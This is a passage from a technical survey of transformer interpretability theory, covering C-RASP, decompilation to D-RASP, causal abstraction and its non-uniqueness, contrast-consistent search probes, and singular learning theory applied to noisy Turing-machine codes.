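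Experiments have so far supported these predictions. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that transformers generalized to longer inputs on the tested tasks that have programs in an extended C-RASP and failed on the others. The theory also explains persistent errors on the flip-flop task, which requires remembering the last value written to a single bit. A hard-attention head could do this perfectly by attending to the latest write, so the hard-attention and C-RASP idealizations disagree here, and trained models behave more as C-RASP predicts. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls C-RASP the standard formalism for studying transformers that generate text.

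The prediction is still about a task, not a particular model. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) classifies the C-RASP criterion as one that gives a yes-or-no result for each task, given a class of position encodings. The criterion therefore can't be used to distinguish between two models that learn the same task when only one of them generalizes.

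### Transformers as "higher-order reasoners"

*The Topos of Transformer Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2024) concludes that several older kinds of network are first-order, whereas transformers are "higher-order reasoners". First-order logic allows general statements about objects, and higher-order logic also allows them about properties and functions. It is easy to read too much into theorems about architectures, and a reader could wrongly take this one to mean that language models reason in a richer logic than earlier networks did.

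A category is a collection of objects and maps between them that can be composed. A topos is a category with enough structure to interpret higher-order logic. This structure includes, for any two objects, an object that represents all the maps from the first to the second. Networks built from linear layers and ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) compute piecewise-linear functions, which form a category with less structure than a topos. Villani and McBurney split an attention layer into two steps. The `choose` step uses the input to set the weights of a linear layer, and the `eval` step applies that layer to the same input. Because `choose` outputs a function, they place the transformer in a larger category that is a topos.

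However, a map in a topos need not involve any reasoning. Sets and functions form a topos, and doubling a number is one of its maps. The larger category also contains all piecewise-linear functions, so ordinary ReLU networks are maps in the same topos as transformers.

Villani and McBurney show that a ReLU network can be split in a similar way, because the input determines which neurons are active and therefore which linear map the network applies. A ReLU network of fixed size can apply only finitely many such maps, while attention weights vary continuously with the input. Given this difference, their suggestion to try input-dependent weights in new designs is reasonable. But they don't examine any trained models, and the theorem implies nothing about how well any network reasons.

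### Decompiling trained transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) examined trained models to find out whether transformers that generalize really contain the short programs that the theory suggests. Some of the researchers had also worked on the 2024 theorem. They trained small transformers with the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, each on a single task. They translated each model into D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a new dialect that keeps soft attention.

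The translation depends on an assumption about layer normalization, a rescaling step that GPT-2 applies to the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer. This step subtracts the vector's mean and divides by the standard deviation, so $(3, 1)$ and $(30, 10)$ both become $(1, -1)$. Since the divisor depends on the whole vector, no one can trace the contributions of the token and the position separately through this step. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by fixed numbers. If the multiplier is 1, the two vectors become $(1, -1)$ and $(10, -10)$. The linear layer-norm assumption is that this replacement barely changes the model's behaviour, and Huang and colleagues test it for every model.

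If the assumption holds exactly, they prove that a D-RASP program with the same outputs exists and show how to compute it from the weights. The program starts with two variables, the token and the position. Their vectors, $e_i$ and $p_i$, add up to the initial residual stream at position $i$. An attention head with combined query and key weights $W$ scores position $j$ as

$$(e_i + p_i)^\top W (e_j + p_j) = e_i^\top W e_j + e_i^\top W p_j + p_i^\top W e_j + p_i^\top W p_j.$$

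Each of the four terms becomes one `select`. The first depends only on the two tokens, so a table with a row and a column for each symbol captures it completely. Later layers work the same way, with a separate variable for each route information can take. A token and its position share coordinates in the stream, but the program can still tell them apart because it identifies a variable by its route from the input, not by its direction.

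The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. In a model with four heads per layer, the heads multiply the number of variables by five, and splitting each MLP into single-input operations doubles the result. Two variables become 20 after one layer, 200 after two and 2,000 after three. Each head in the fourth layer needs a `select` for every pair of those 2,000 variables, so the four heads need 16 million lines. For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the exact translation of a one-layer model has 56 lines, and that of a four-layer model has 16,201,616.

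Huang and colleagues shorten the program in two ways. First, they prune it by training gates to replace as many parts of the model's computation as possible with zeros or constants while keeping the outputs close to the original. They do this in stages, so they never have to write out the full program. Second, they try to replace the remaining tables and MLPs with simple primitives from a library, such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one less than the query". If no primitive fits, a person can inspect how the operation's inputs relate to its outputs.

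A decompilation counts as successful if the program's predictions match the original model's at every position on at least 90% of random test inputs. Huang and colleagues say they chose the 90% threshold by common sense.

For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, the 56-line and 16-million-line programs both shrank to the same three lines. Those lines work as follows on `abbab`.

| Line | Operation | Result for `abbab` |
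|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average over all tokens so far with equal attention | a: 2/7, b: 3/7 |
| 2 | Use each symbol's share as its score | b scores higher than a |
| 3 | Turn the scores into probabilities | b is the most likely answer |

The shares are sevenths because the model also sees a marker before the string and another after it. The decompiled program is essentially the RASP program worked out by hand above, but it came from trained weights. Huang and colleagues trained ten one-layer models from different random starting points and were able to decompile all ten. Pruning left seven different computation graphs, but simplification reduced them all to one program, so in this case the program is a more stable description than the circuit.

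The program for copying strings without repeated symbols is the familiar induction circuit. The program for sorting numbers attends to values larger than the current one and favours the smallest. The pipeline found no primitive for the sorting program's MLP, but inspection showed that the MLP picks out the number with the most attention.

### When decompilation fails

The models were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. The counts below are for the model that generalized best on each task, among many with different sizes and training settings, so they are not success rates for typical transformers.

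| Tasks | Best model generalized | Of these, decompiled | Best model did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, copying and binary addition | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Decompilation can distinguish between models that a task-level theory treats alike. Two models trained on copying without repetition were both perfect on the training lengths, but decompilation produced a program only for the smaller one, which had two layers with one head each. On inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, that model scored 99.1%, while the larger one, which had four layers with four heads each, scored 0%.

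Decompilability is strongly but not strictly linked to generalization. Models for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep could be decompiled, but the model for depth 3 failed the layer-norm test and could not, even though it generalized perfectly. Conversely, on a task that interleaves three majority problems, two of ten retrained models could be decompiled, although none of the ten generalized well. A model for strings with an even number of a's both generalized perfectly and could be decompiled. This is consistent with the star-free theorem because the model had position encodings and soft attention.

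Huang and colleagues also tested whether the non-generalizing models contain a good program for short inputs. They took six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor at greater lengths, and looked for a program that matched each model only up to 50 tokens. Three models passed this test, and three still failed. The programs found for the three that passed don't explain why those models break down on longer inputs, because they don't reproduce the errors.

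Huang and colleagues conclude from these failures that models that don't generalize rely on tangled heuristics, with no short program to find. This is plausible, but the method also failed on five models that do generalize, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that no program exists. Either way, the pattern is a problem for safety work, because the method works best on models that already behave well in unfamiliar conditions, while an explanation would be most valuable for models that are going to fail.

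### An exact translation is not yet an explanation

The 16-million-line program has the same outputs as the model, given the layer-norm assumption, and is written in a language with precise rules, but it doesn't help anyone understand the model. A corollary of Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows the same problem more clearly. For any transformer the theorem covers, first-order formulas turn each input into two whole numbers, and the transformer's answer is one particular bit of their quotient. That description would fit both a spam filter and a toxicity classifier without explaining how either works.

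Another problem with earlier translations into logic, as Huang and colleagues point out, is that they usually produce one formula for each dimension of the residual stream, and single dimensions seldom mean anything on their own. The size of a D-RASP program doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, and most of its tables refer to tokens or positions. This makes it a better starting point, but it still needs pruning to be readable.

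Pruning also makes the program inexact. A program that passes the 90% threshold may disagree with the model on up to one input in ten, and researchers measure its agreement with the model on random samples. The theorem supplied the exact translation, but the three-line program is supported by intervention and testing, as a circuit is. The program does cover more inputs, since researchers usually find a circuit for one template of input, while a program applies to strings of any length the model accepts.

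The simplification steps refit some MLPs and replace learned tables with cleaner ones, so the final program is partly new, though it behaves like the model. Whether the network implements this program depends on what counts as implementation.

### From small transformers to language models

Bakalova (2026), in a blog post also called *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, says the results hold in a controllable setting of small models and simple tasks. The models had one, two or four layers and between 16 and 256 dimensions. They used absolute position encodings (a learned vector for each position), which most modern language models no longer use. Huang and colleagues chose these encodings because the theory of length generalization is most developed for them.

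For larger models, the main obstacle may be size rather than layer normalization. Huang and colleagues cite work that fine-tuned language models to do without layer normalization's input-dependent division, with little loss in performance. The counting rule that gives 16 million lines for four layers of four heads gives more than $10^{32}$ for the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Staged pruning avoids writing these lines out, but it still has to find the few that matter. The tables also grow with the vocabulary. A table for pairs of tokens is easy to read when the alphabet has two symbols, but GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives about 2.5 billion entries.

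The tasks also differ. Finding the most frequent symbol has a definite set of inputs and one right answer for each, so it is clear what a program has to match. Huang and colleagues think a short program probably couldn't express a whole language model, which has also learned grammar and facts about the world. They find it more plausible that language models contain small programs for particular algorithmic tasks, but leave testing this to future work. Their best evidence is that researchers have found induction heads in real language models, and these do the same job as the program extracted from the copying model.

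## When a network counts as implementing a program

Two programs can compute the same outputs in different ways. For example, one program might add three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ by starting with $a + b$, and another by starting with $b + c$. We can't distinguish them by testing the final sum. To decide which one a network implements, we have to look at intermediate values, and we need a rule for matching parts of the network to variables in the program. The most developed rule is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

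### Intervening and then mapping

The theory treats the network and the program as causal models. A causal model is a list of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides a mechanism, for instance by fixing a variable at 2. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the program. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into values of the program's variables, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the program. The program abstracts the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

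$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and run the program with it. Both sides must give the same values.

Take the program that computes $s = a + b$ and then $t = s + c$. Suppose a network has two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = 2(a+b) + c, \qquad h_2 = a + b, \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

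For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden units are 14 and 5, and the network correctly outputs 9. Since $h_2$ always equals $a + b$, the obvious guess is that $h_2$ is the program's variable $s$. We can test this by setting $h_2$ to the value $s$ takes on another input, such as 2 when $a = b = 1$.

| | Program | Network, with $s = h_2$ and $h_1$ left alone | Network, with $s = h_2$ and $r = h_1 - 2h_2$ |
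|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $s = 5$, $t = 9$ | $h = (14, 5)$, $y = 9$ | $s = 5$, $r = 4$, $y = 9$ |
| Set $s$ to 2 | $s = 2$ | $h = (14, 2)$ | $s = 2$, $r = 4$, so $h = (8, 2)$ |
| After | $t = 6$ | $y = 12$ | $y = 6$ |

The guess fails because $h_1$ also depends on $a + b$, even though a classifier reading $h_2$ would predict $s$ perfectly. In the last column, we describe the hidden layer with two new coordinates, $s$ and $r$, and change one while holding the other fixed. This method works for all numbers, since $y = h_1 - h_2 = s + r$ and $r$ is always $c$.

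Replacing a value with one from another input in this way is called an interchange intervention. Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such interventions after which the network and the program give the same output.

Geiger and colleagues work through a larger case, in which the task is to decide whether two pairs of shapes are either both equal or both unequal. The natural program compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so there are $81^2 = 6{,}561$ ways to run one input while taking one intermediate value from another, and $81^3 = 531{,}441$ ways to take both intermediate values from other inputs. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to implement the program, and code confirmed that the two agree under all of these interventions. In a network trained on the same task,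 the program was not visible in the weights and appeared only after gradient descent had found a suitable rotation of a hidden layer.

### Refinement and abstract interpretation

Computer scientists have related detailed systems to simpler ones for decades, for example through abstract interpretation, which analyses a program by running it on coarse descriptions of its data. If the descriptions are "even" and "odd", adding two numbers and then describing the sum gives the same result as describing the numbers and then adding the descriptions. Geiger and colleagues show that abstract interpretation can be seen as a special case of causal abstraction, in which each abstract variable describes a single concrete one. In practice, program analysis often requires less than exact agreement. If the descriptions are "positive" and "negative", the sum of a positive and a negative number could have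 either sign, so the analyser returns "unknown", which is still sound because it includes the true result.

Refinement relates a detailed program to an abstract specification. For example, a programmer may store a set of names as a sorted list. The map from the list to the set discards the order, and the programmer proves that every operation on the list corresponds to a permitted operation on the set. Such a proof covers the states the program reaches by running, whereas causal abstraction also covers states an experimenter forces on the network partway through a run.

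A more important difference is that a strange map does no harm in refinement. As long as the proof goes through, the program's behaviour meets the specification. But an interpretability researcher can already observe the network's behaviour and wants to learn how the network produces it. If any map is allowed, finding one may reveal nothing about how the network works.

### Newman's relations and Putnam's rock

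The same problem arose in philosophy in the 1920s. Bertrand Russell argued that science reveals only the structure of the world behind our perceptions, and in 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected that we would then know almost nothing about that world. Suppose someone claims that five pebbles stand in some relation with the structure of a chain. We can list the pebbles in any order and say that one pebble is related to another if it comes earlier on the list. The claim is therefore true of any five objects. It becomes informative only when we specify which relations count, such as "is heavier than".

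Hilary Putnam applied similar reasoning to computation in 1988. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes his result that every ordinary open system realizes every finite automaton without inputs or outputs, for any number of steps. Suppose a rock passes through four distinct physical states, and an automaton alternates between ON and OFF. If we define ON as "the first or third state" and OFF as "the second or fourth", the rock has run the automaton.

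The natural reply is that a real implementation must also match the computation in cases that never occur. If the automaton had started in OFF, it would have moved to ON, but our definition doesn't specify what the rock would have done. David Chalmers further required that separate parts of the physical system correspond to separate parts of the computational state and affect one another as the computation requires. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), however, Putnam's argument can be extended to all the cases that never occur if we can define states arbitrarily, including by joining unrelated ones with "or".

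Neural networks make this dispute less abstract, because researchers can set any activation to any value and see what happens. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal abstraction to make the idea behind Chalmers's requirement precise. On their definition, whether a network implements a program depends on which class of translations we permit. The class might contain only rotations of a layer, as in the trained network above, or every invertible function.

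### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria pick out a single explanation. They trained a network to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough for an exhaustive search.

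They first ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error. They then assigned logic gates to each circuit's neurons in every way consistent with the activations, which gave about 536 assignments per circuit on average and 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting from a program. Exclusive-or has many formulas, such as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". They took two candidate formulas and looked for neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate values under interchange interventions. They found 159 ways to match intermediate values to neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each formula.

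Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. A bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

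Some of these conflicts are more serious than others. Méloux and colleagues count the same formula in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network may contain redundant copies of a computation, in which case both explanations are correct. The circuit interpretations also had to fit only the activations that occur when the network runs normally. A conflict between two different formulas that both pass every interchange intervention is harder to dismiss, because the formulas imply different intermediate values.

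### When the map does the work

The addition example shows how two programs can both pass. Consider a different network:

$$h_1 = a, \qquad h_2 = b + c, \qquad h_3 = c, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The network adds $b$ and $c$ first, and its output doesn't use $h_3$. But we can define $s = h_1 + h_2 - h_3$, which always equals $a + b$, and keep $h_1$ and $h_3$ as the other two coordinates. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden units are 2, 7 and 4, so $s$ is 5. Setting $s$ to 2 with the other coordinates fixed changes $h_2$ to 4, and the output becomes 6, as in the program that adds $a$ and $b$ first. This works for all numbers because $y = s + h_3 = s + c$. The network therefore counts as implementing both programs.

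The idle unit, $h_3$, makes the second reading possible. Without it, the inputs 2, 3, 4 and 2, 4, 3 produce the same hidden values, 2 and 7. Since $s$ should be 5 for the first input and 6 for the second, no map of the hidden layer could recover $s$.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. They make five assumptions:

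1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same state at any layer, so each layer retains all the information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
4. The program's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

If these assumptions hold, any invertible map of each layer is allowed, and interventions are limited to values that can arise from actual inputs, then every program that solves the task is an abstraction of the network. Roughly, the second assumption lets the map compute the value of any program variable from the layer's state, even if the network itself never does. The third lets the map translate an altered value back into a state that gives the required output.

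The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds almost surely for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice.

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of three kinds. The simplest left each layer's coordinates unchanged, the second rotated or reflected them, and the most flexible was an invertible neural network. On the equality task with two pairs, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which might suggest that the network had finished comparing the pairs by then. With the flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, and it still exceeded 80% on networks with random weights.

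The result was more striking for language models, which had to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The program has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Of the Pythia models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But flexible maps matched the program perfectly to untrained models of every size. An untrained model has not learned to track names, so the map must have supplied that ability.

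On the equality task, a program that first copies one of the inputs scored only about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their flexible map was too small for this program. In another of their experiments, a map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names.

### Logical consistency as a sign of belief

The same problem affected an early attempt to use logic to find out what language models believe. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to detect when a model writes something false despite having better information. They reasoned that a representation of truth must be logically consistent, and that few other features would be.

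Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations on both and removes the average difference between "Yes" texts and "No" texts. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations along one direction, to give each text a probability of being true. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the two texts, the loss for the pair is

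$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities sum to one. The second discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. It equals 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. Training does not use the correct answers.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with correct labels. When Burns and colleagues gave one model a prompt full of wrong answers, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not fall.

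A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss doesn't single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of questions, such as containing the letter q, let $p^+$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and let $p^-$ be $1 - p^+$. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. The paper also proves that, for a slightly corrected loss, any probe can be changed to give any set of answers at the same loss, by replacing both probabilities with one minus their values wherever the answer should change.

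Adding more logical rules would not have fixed this. Ten unrelated yes-or-no questions have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of answers, and all of them satisfy the rule for negation. If we add rules for "and" and "or", all 1,024 remain, because those rules only determine the truth of compound statements from the truth of their parts. Logicians want this, since a valid argument must hold under every interpretation, but it means that consistency can't identify the interpretation that matches the world. Extra rules could help with the smaller problem that the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues describe how conjunctions could in principle decide that.

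Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show that bad probes exist, but not that training finds them. In their experiments, training often did find them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes instead identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Alice's opinions obey the rule for negation just as the truth does. Farquhar and colleagues also cite evidence that a standard statistical method without the consistency loss is about 97% as effective, so the logic probably contributed little to the original success.

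*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes fixing the method by grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately before training the probe. This reduces the effect of distractions like the random words, but it doesn't separate the model's knowledge from what a character it is simulating would say.

### What could justify a restriction?

Since unrestricted maps prove too little, researchers need a reason to accept some maps and reject others. Most often, they allow only linear maps. Attention heads and MLPs start by applying a linear map to the residual stream, so later layers can easily use information that is linearly readable. Geiger and colleagues also knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so when they memorize sequences. This is a reason to try linear maps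 first, but it depends on an empirical claim about how networks store information, and a study that permits only linear maps can't test that claim. Linearity is also not always enough. The map that found $a + b$ in a network that adds $b + c$ was linear, and Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy on the task, so those maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

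The architecture can also restrict the map. The decompiled programs described earlier identify each variable by its route from the input, which leaves much less freedom in choosing the map than a search over all directions in a layer.

A broader proposal is to prefer simple maps, and a result from training gives it some support. As the 410-million-parameter model learned to complete the sentences, simpler and simpler maps were enough, as we would expect if the network were learning to do computation that the map had been doing. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers who used classifiers to probe activations faced the same trade-off for years without settling it.

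The simplicity of the program also matters. Suppose a network compares shapes correctly except for one pair that it wrongly treats as equal. A program with that exception built in matches the network exactly, while the plain equality program matches it on every pair but that one. Geiger and colleagues point out that we may still prefer the plain program, because it lets us say that the network misrepresents that pair. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can settle every case, and ask whether one extra node is enough reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

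Requiring the map to work on new cases is easier to justify, because we usually want an explanation in order to predict what a system will do next. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every program that some translation reveals, since each translation provides a way to control the network, but they deny that all of these implementations explain its behaviour. If a child who has compared pairs of shapes and faces is using the general equality program, the child should also succeed with arrows. They also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison that switches from dollars to lira.

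The map that failed on unfamiliar names would fail this test, but a larger map trained on more names might pass it, even on an untrained model. A useful control is therefore to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights and credit the trained network only with its improvement over that baseline. Even then, success on new names does not guarantee success on sentences of a different form, and the most important cases for safety may be ones that nobody thought to test.

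One could also stop expecting a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need to choose between explanations of it. It is still hard to say which differences between explanations can be ignored.

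*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, the two ways of adding three numbers are not equivalent. One network above implements both, but removing its idle unit leaves a network that implements only one.

Nobody can list every implementation, so the paper estimates equivalence by sampling. It creates variants of each model by altering components that seem irrelevant to the task, then checks whether a model's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If they don't, the two models probably share an interpretation, and the test doesn't require specifying what it is.

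The paper tests this on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four hand-written programs sorted the list, two counted its entries, and each program had 100 implementations. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while sorting programs scored 0.01 against counting programs. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, Pythia models scored 0.73 among themselves and GPT-2 models 0.92, but the score across the two families was 0.13. This low score fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

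This could save a lot of work, because researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a larger one with the same interpretation. But the procedure relies on a previously identified circuit to decide which components are irrelevant, so it depends on which of the possible circuits was chosen. It also compares representations only up to linear transformations, which assumes that linear maps are the right ones.

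## Linear logic and the geometry of learning

Matching a trained network to a program requires deciding which maps between them to allow. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) start from the program instead. They place programs in a continuous space, introduce small errors while a program runs, and study how the loss changes. Which errors increase the loss depends on how the program works, so the shape of the loss carries information about the program's structure. Their work, which even calls interpretability "the new (old) logic", is the most developed attempt to connect proof theory with learning theory.

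### Linear logic and copying

Linear logic, unlike ordinary logic, treats assumptions as resources that a proof uses up. If $A$ stands for having a dollar and $B$ for having a coffee, the linear implication $A \multimap B$ uses up one dollar to produce one coffee. A proof may copy or discard an assumption only if its type is marked with $!$, as in $!A$. Because copying is explicit, we can count how often a proof uses each input.

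Murfet and Troiani work with plain proofs, in which that count doesn't depend on the inputs. A program is not plain if one of its inputs sets how many times it repeats an operation.

For plain proofs, there is a simple way to understand the derivative of a proof, an idea due to Thomas Ehrhard and Laurent Regnier. The derivative of $x^3$ works the same way. Write it as $x \cdot x \cdot x$, replace one copy at a time with $v$, and add the results:

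$$v \cdot x \cdot x + x \cdot v \cdot x + x \cdot x \cdot v = 3x^2 v.$$

If a proof uses an input $n$ times, its derivative replaces one of the $n$ copies at a time with a different input and adds the $n$ results.

This leads to an unusual model of noise, in which errors occur in separate uses of a symbol rather than in the symbol itself. Suppose a program reads a bit twice and checks that the two readings agree. The bit is 0, but each reading independently returns 1 with probability $w$. The check fails when exactly one reading is wrong, which has probability $2w(1-w)$. The derivative of this probability at $w = 0$ is 2, which is the number of single misreadings that make the check fail. The derivative does not count a flip of the bit itself before the program starts, because both readings would then agree and the check would pass.

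### Singular learning theory

The learning theory here is Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) introduces as a theory of Bayesian statistics that covers deep neural networks. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over weights and updates it on data to get a posterior. The posterior probability of a region of weight space depends on how well its weights fit the data and on how much volume the well-fitting weights occupy.

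Classical approximations assume that the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from its minimum. In a singular model, the loss can stay flat or rise more slowly in some directions. The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how flat the loss is near the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$. The table gives three loss functions of two weights that each range from −1 to 1.

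| Loss | $\lambda$ | Share of weights with loss below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 | 0.008% |
| $w_1^2$ | 1/2 | 1% |
| $w_1^4$ | 1/4 | 10% |

A lower coefficient means a more degenerate minimum. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* describes the coefficient as a continuous measure of how many parameters are effectively in use.

Watanabe's main formula concerns the free energy $F_n$ of a region around a solution $w^*$ after $n$ examples. The region's posterior probability is proportional to $e^{-F_n}$, and

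$$F_n = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n + O_p(\log\log n),$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the examples. If two solutions fit equally well, the loss terms cancel and the posterior increasingly favours the one with the lower coefficient. With coefficients of 1 and 1/2 and 10,000 examples, the $\lambda \log n$ terms favour the second solution by a factor of 100.

Under the formula, a wrong solution can also be more probable than the correct one until there is enough data. Suppose the wrong solution has a coefficient of 2 and the correct one has a coefficient of 6, but the wrong solution's loss is 0.001 higher per example. Ignoring the smaller terms, the wrong solution is more probable until $0.001n$ exceeds $4\log n$, at about 43,000 examples.

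### From a Turing machine to a noisy code

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. Murfet and Troiani's main example, `detectA`, accepts a string of A's and B's if it contains an A. The machine starts in the state "reject" with its head on the first symbol.

| State | Symbol read | Next state | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reject | blank | reject | blank | stay |
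| reject | A | accept | A | stay |
| reject | B | reject | B | right |
| accept | blank | accept | blank | stay |
| accept | A | accept | A | stay |
| accept | B | accept | B | stay |

On the input BA, the machine moves past the B in its first step, then reads the A and accepts in its second.

A universal machine can simulate `detectA` by reading this table from its own tape. Murfet and Troiani use a simplified universal machine that handles only a fixed set of symbols and states. To make the table continuous, they replace each entry in the last three columns with a probability distribution, so that "accept" might become "accept" with probability 0.99 and "reject" with probability 0.01. Each row allows two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong moves, so the six rows give 30 types of error. The noisy codes therefore form a 30-dimensional space with the ordinary machines at its corners.

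Whenever the universal machine needs an entry, it draws a fresh sample, as in the example of the bit read twice. Murfet and Troiani derive the exact rule by encoding a fixed number of simulated steps as a plain proof. They build on earlier work, including Waring's 2021 thesis, *Geometric Perspectives on Program Synthesis and Semantics*, which developed algebraic methods for computing the learning coefficient of such codes.

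The learner's task is to infer the table from examples of inputs and correct outputs. Every correct machine minimizes the loss. Since the loss is awkward to differentiate by hand, Murfet and Troiani study a polynomial instead:

$$H(w) = \sum_x q(x)\, p(\text{wrong output} \mid x, w)^2,$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability of input $x$. After they smooth the output probabilities slightly, $H$ and the loss above its minimum stay within constant factors of each other near a correct machine. The two functions therefore have the same learning coefficient and the same flat directions to second order.

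### Counting the misreadings that matter

An error syndrome records which uses of the table's entries return a wrong value, and which value they return. The influence function $g_i(x)$ counts the syndromes with a single misreading, of type $i$, that make the output wrong on input $x$. If $w_i$ is the small probability of a type $i$ misreading, then

$$p(\text{wrong output} \mid x, w) \approx \sum_i g_i(x)\, w_i.$$

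Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives $H$ to second order, so

$$\frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial w_i\, \partial w_j} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[g_i(x)\, g_j(x)\big].$$

Murfet and Troiani prove a similar formula for every higher derivative, using syndromes with more misreadings.

Errors in reading two entries of `detectA` illustrate what the formula detects. The machine runs for two steps on the inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, which are equally likely. Error 1 is misreading "accept" as "reject" in the row for A and "reject". Error 2 is misreading "right" as "stay" in the row for B and "reject". A single misreading of either type can make the output wrong only on BA.

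Error 1 can do so in one way, by giving the wrong state in the second step, so $g_1(\text{BA}) = 1$. Error 2 can do so in two ways, because the universal machine compares the current symbol with every row and draws a new sample for each comparison. If the misreading happens at the row for A and "reject", the universal machine misses the correct match. If it happens at the row for B and "reject", the universal machine finds a false match further down and overwrites the correct answer. So $g_2(\text{BA}) = 2$, and the matrix of averages is

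$$\frac{1}{6}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

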